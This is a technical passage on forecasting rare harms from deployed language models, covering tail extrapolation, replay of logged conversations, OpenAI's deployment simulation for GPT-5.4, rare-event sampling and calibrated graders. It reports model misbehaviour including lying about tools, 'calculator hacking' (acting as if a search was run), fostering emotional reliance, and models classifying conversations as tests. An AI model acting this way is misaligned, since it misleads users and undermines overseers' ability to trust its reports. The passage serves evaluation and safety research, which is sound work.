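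Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling replies, but a model could express the same information in many ways. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any reply that a judge considers harmful, using their method for seeking out rare outputs. They found that these estimates, combined with extreme value theory, could predict average and worst-case harm on unseen queries.

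These forecasts don't need a density ratio, because the developer can run the new version. But they are based on scores of the text, so they can't measure injuries to users.

### A worst case with a different cause

All of these methods assume that the same process produces the worst cases and the moderate ones. Suppose the 200 losses above 50 units all come from ordinary coding mistakes. A separate failure, in which the assistant wipes a company's servers, causes a loss of 100,000 units and occurs once in 20 million conversations. About 61% of logs of 10 million conversations contain no such case. From one of those logs, with $g = 0.5$, the formula estimates the one-in-100-million loss at 2,200 units, but the true figure is at least 100,000. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this error, because it is based only on the ordinary mistakes.

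In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found evidence of this weakness in the elicitation forecasts. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to another 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, even though the number of prompts increased less than tenfold.

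Forecast error can come from three sources. Random variation in the evaluation set usually makes the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the evaluation set makes it too low. A better forecasting formula can't fix this third error if the model's behavior on common prompts carries little information about its behavior on the rare kind.

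Their remedy is to repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, then fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast error. To discourage the model from matching the forecast by becoming riskier, they let an update use a prompt's score only if the update would lower that score. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, fine-tuning cut the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a median factor of 3.3. The training set must contain the rare kind of prompt for the model to learn from it, so a danger that nobody has collected examples of would probably remain.

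### Checking the forecast as deployment grows

Jones and colleagues argue that developers can keep testing and refining forecasts after release. Developers can use the highest elicitation probability so far to judge how close the model is to the behavior, and use new queries to check whether the line still fits. Using current queries also reduces the risk that the evaluation set is out of date. Their experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so a staged release would test the method at scales they could not simulate.

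Such checks can settle the disagreement in the first example, because in 100 million conversations a tail index of 0.5 implies about one loss above 2,200 units, while 0.7 implies about nine. Before release, a developer could try a smaller check by fitting the tail on one million of ten million logged conversations and comparing the forecast with the losses in the other nine million.

A forecast that has fit the data so far can still miss a failure with a separate cause. After 10 million new conversations, there would still be about a 61% chance that the server failure had not appeared, and the forecast based on coding mistakes could look accurate until the first company lost its data. A developer can check forecasts of elicitation probabilities by sampling replies that no user sees, but each observation that corrects a forecast of injuries or financial losses is a harm that has already happened.

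## What is gained by running the new version on old conversations?

Before release, the developer can have the new version write the next reply in logged conversations. If a grader can recognise a harm in the text, the developer can then estimate it by counting the harmful replies, without a density ratio.

### Counting instead of reweighting

The estimated harm rate is the share of the new version's replies that the grader marks as harmful. Its precision doesn't depend on how much the two versions differ. If one reply in 100,000 is harmful, 10 million replays give a relative error of 10%. Reweighting a log of the same size gives a relative error of 316% when harmful replies are 1,000 times as probable under the new version as under the old one.

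The gain is largest for behavior that the old version almost never showed. In the earlier example, the new version writes a certain deletion command in one reply out of 5,000, and the old version in one out of 50 million. A log of 10 million conversations probably doesn't contain the command at all, but 100,000 replays contain it about 20 times. No user received the replayed replies, however, so they don't show how often the command destroys a user's data. Until the developer knows that, the command could add anything from zero to 1 in 5,000 to the harm rate.

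A replay stops after one reply, so the rest of the conversation stays counterfactual too, and the developer doesn't see whether the user follows the advice, objects or asks for more. At the tenth turn, the new version is also continuing from nine replies that the old version wrote. If the new version tends to agree with a deluded user a little more at every turn, replays miss most of the build-up. After release, users may also bring different requests, especially if the new version can do things the old one couldn't.

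A simulated user can extend the conversation, but errors accumulate. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* explains that the simulator and the agent have to take turns, because the agent can't choose an action before it sees the result of the last one. An error at one step therefore carries over to the next. If a simulated user has a 5% chance per turn of doing something no real user would do, about 40% of ten-turn conversations contain at least one such turn.

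### OpenAI's forecasts for the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues call their version of this method deployment simulation. They tested it on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample left out business customers, API users, users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, and conversations with attached files.

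Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old version, and keep everything up to and including each message.
2. Let the new version write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Grade the replies with fixed instructions, and use the rate in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

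The graders were language models that checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as help with self-harm, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about tools. The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release in March 2026. After the release, the team improved the simulation and froze the revised forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

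Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others and most keep roughly the same rate from one version to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing the previous version's rates.

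Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. Thirteen rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%). The baseline, a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehavior before, was right for 7 (54%). Three of the baseline's six misses were on extremism, where no version gave an unsafe reply to the difficult prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. On the other ten rates, the simulation was right nine times and the baseline seven.

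The next table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous version | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

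The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 21 times too low, and the previous version's rate would have been a better guess.

Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall than the previous version's rates, but the results did not support this ($p = 0.66$). The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so it can't trust the simulation only for those.

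The extremism forecast shows how little data there is when rates are close to one in 100,000. If the team replayed about 200,000 conversations, as the published sample sizes suggest, the forecast is based on about two flagged replies. The real rate would have produced about nine on average, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of conversations simulated this way as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of those in each conventional test suite. The automatic search would also have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This is a single success with a fairly common behavior, as the team knew of no other new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

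### Is the simulation wrong, or have the contexts changed?

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes after the release of GPT-5.4. Here $r(X \to Y)$ is the misbehavior rate when model $X$ answers contexts from the deployment of model $Y$. Comparing $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ with the real GPT-5.4 rate isolates the error from the simulated environment, since both rates use contexts from the same deployment. Comparing $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ with $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ isolates the effect of the change in contexts, which includes both new requests and the new version's own earlier replies.

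The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the environment was inaccurate because it generated replies with different software from the real product's, a problem the team has since fixed. A developer can look for such problems before release by replaying the old version on its own contexts and comparing the results with the log.

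The small effect of context shift is encouraging, but these releases were successive models in one series. The team warns that the results provide little evidence about releases that give a model substantially new abilities. It also found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one deployment than between neighboring ones, so recent contexts may give better forecasts than older ones. Changes to the system prompt during each deployment may explain part of that variation.

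Coding agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, networks and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to forecast. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with coding agents. A third model tried to pick the real session from a pair. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, when the simulator had the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. The original session is less useful when the new version takes a very different path, so poor overlap can make a simulation less realistic even though simulation needs no density ratio.

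Outside researchers can't access private logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat contexts and 1.75 with recent private ones.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models. Across 19 categories, the forecast rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. The replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate, although the original conversations came from much older models. For six categories related to agents' work, the errors were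 about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools.

### Looking for replies that are too rare to replay

Williams and colleagues say that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. It has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once. OpenAI says its published experiments could measure rates down to about one in 200,000 messages, so the running example's rate of one in 100,000 is only just measurable at that scale.

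Stratified sampling replays more of the contexts where harm is likely and then corrects for the imbalance. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of the 10 million logged contexts, and 90% of the new version's harmful replies occur in them. The developer replays all 100,000 flagged contexts and 900,000 of the others, and combines the two harm rates in their original proportions:

$$\hat p = 0.01\,\hat p_{\text{flagged}} + 0.99\,\hat p_{\text{other}}.$$

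If one reply in 100,000 is harmful overall, the relative error is about 14%, compared with 32% for a million contexts chosen at random. The developer can expect 90 harmful replies in the flagged group and about one in the unflagged group. That unflagged reply has 11 times the weight of a flagged one and accounts for more than half of the remaining variance. Harms that the classifier doesn't recognise are therefore still hard to measure.

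Importance sampling changes the replies instead of the contexts. Angell and colleagues sample replies from a modified model that gives harmful ones more often, then apply the weighted estimator. They matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is less certain for the rarest replies, since an ordinary estimate of 1 in 1,000 is based on only ten harmful replies. They also give a formula for longer conversations but did not test it. The formula needs a model of the user and multiplies together one density ratio per turn, so the weights can again become extreme.

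An accurate estimate for one context may not apply to a very similar one. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, and the rewording often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In one case the probability was about 1 in 7 million for the original wording and 1 in 700 for the worst rewording. A developer that wants a deployment-wide rate therefore has to average over many contexts.

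Importance sampling can be worse than simple replay when it draws many replies from each of a few contexts. Suppose one context in 10,000 has a 10% chance of a harmful reply and the rest have none, so the overall rate is 1 in 100,000. Replaying five million contexts with one reply each produces about 50 harmful replies, for a relative error of 14%. If the developer instead uses 10,000 contexts and draws 500 replies for each from the modified model, there is a 37% chance that none of the contexts is dangerous. Importance sampling helps most when the risk is spread over many contexts or when the developer already knows which contexts to examine.

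### Experiments with probabilities down to one in a billion

Earlier work held the output rule fixed and drew the inputs at random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a small model would choose a particular token next. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method they tested could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

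One group of methods used importance sampling over inputs, and another, activation extrapolation, used the model's internal activations. The best activation extrapolation method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

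Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \log\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer couldn't fit such a formula because they wouldn't know any true probabilities.

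Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test with a loss that stays finite at zero. They also added a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $s$ be a score that measures how close the model is to the rare output, and let $L_1 < \dots < L_K$ be rising thresholds, the last of which is the event itself. With $L_0 = -\infty$,

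$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

At each level, the method discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. If each of five levels keeps a tenth of the samples, the event has a probability of 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 independent samples per level, the relative error would be about 21%, compared with about 450% for 5,000 ordinary samples. In practice the gain is smaller, because the copies are not fully independent. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as samples get closer to the event. For a single token, the score is the gap between its value and the highest value among the other tokens, but for harm in a long conversation the developer would have to invent one.

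In these experiments, importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Splitting had less bias but more scatter from token to token. Splitting did better than activation extrapolation, or about as well, when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. Activation extrapolation did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more. Before picking a method, a developer should therefore decide how much worse it is to miss a harm than to raise a false alarm.

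Both studies used models with at most four layers and a single output token. Wu and Hilton also drew the tokens of each input independently, so their inputs did not resemble conversations. The results show that probabilities far too small to measure by ordinary sampling can be estimated, but not yet for the replies of a deployed model.

### Can a cheap grader stand in for scarce outcomes?

Replays produce far more replies than experts can read. Landesberg and Narayan grade every reply with a cheap language model and use a small set of trusted labels to learn what its scores mean. Let $s$ be the cheap score and $y$ the trusted label. On the labelled set $L$, the analyst fits a function $\hat f$ that predicts $y$ from $s$ and never decreases as $s$ rises. The estimate for $m$ replays is

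$$\hat V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \hat f(s_j) + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L}\big(y_i - \hat f^{(-i)}(s_i)\big).$$

The second term corrects the average prediction error. For each labelled record, it uses a function $\hat f^{(-i)}$ fitted without that record. The fit can also account for the reply's length, because language-model graders are often biased toward long answers.

In the experiment with Chatbot Arena prompts, labelling 5% of the replies was enough to rank 99% of pairs of configurations correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling them all. The average across all sample sizes and label budgets was 94%. The raw scores also ranked most pairs correctly, but their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value, while the calibrated intervals did about 95% of the time. However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5 and not from consequences for users, so the experiment shows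 that a cheap grader can approximate an expensive one.

The calibration carries over to a new version only if its average error there is still zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[y - \hat f(s)\big] = 0.$$

Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking this with 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new version. The larger model and the configuration with a changed prompt passed. The deliberately unhelpful configuration failed because the calibrated scores for its replies were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate experiment on code, a model's grades for its own work were 0.065 too high.

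Calibration can also fail when the new version gets scores outside the range in the labelled set, since $\hat f$ is flat there, or when the grader's behavior drifts over time. If the new version changes tone and gives dangerous advice in a calm style that the grader tends to score as safe, $\hat f$ will underestimate the harm.

Checking the average isn't enough for rare harms. If one reply in 100,000 is harmful, 99.8% of audits with 200 labels contain no harmful reply, so the check would almost certainly pass even if the grader missed every one. The developer could include more harmful replies in the labelled set, but that distorts the calibration. In an experiment on preferences, where about half of the cases were positive, a calibration set with 30% positives lowered the estimate by 0.14. Weighting each labelled record by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this distortion.

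A developer can estimate injuries by learning from the old log how often injury followed each score, but must assume that a given score carries the same risk under the new version. The developer can test that assumption only after users have read the new version's replies.

### Where embeddings still help

Kernel mean embeddings can show how contexts have changed. During a staged release, the developer observes contexts from both versions, so it can use the ordinary MMD to compare them without a density ratio. Before release, it can compare the contexts it plans to replay with those from the latest week. The witness function then shows which kinds of conversation have become more common.

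Small, high-risk groups of conversations need extra weight in this comparison. Suppose conversations with signs of suicidal intent rise from 0.05% to 0.1% of all conversations. Under a Gaussian kernel, this moves the MMD by at most 0.0007, while the typical noise with 100,000 varied contexts from each period is about 0.0045. Multiplying the kernel by a risk weight for each context makes the change easier to detect, as severity weights do for outcomes. The developer can then correct the forecast. If this group accounted for half of the harmful replies before the rise, doubling its share raises the overall rate of harmful replies by about 50%.

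Embeddings can also combine replays with the consequences in the old log, using coarse categories $c$ of reply, such as those a grader flags and those it doesn't. The replays supply the new version's share of each category, $\pi(c)$, and the log supplies $\mu_c$, the average feature vector of the outcomes that followed such replies. Under the usual assumption for coarse categories, that each leads to the same outcomes under both versions,

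$$\mu_\pi = \sum_c \pi(c)\,\mu_c.$$

In the running example, suppose the grader flags 1,000 of the old version's 10 million replies, and 50 of the 100 severe harms followed a flagged reply. In the replays, the grader flags the new version's replies three times as often. Each harm that followed a flagged reply therefore counts three times and each of the others once, so the estimated harm rate rises from 1 to 2 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 11%. The embedding also shows how the kinds of harm would change. If the harms after flagged replies were mostly overdoses and the others were mostly financial losses, the new version's estimated distribution shifts towards overdoses.

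Before release, experts can partly check whether flagged replies from the two versions are equally dangerous by reading some from each without knowing which version wrote them.
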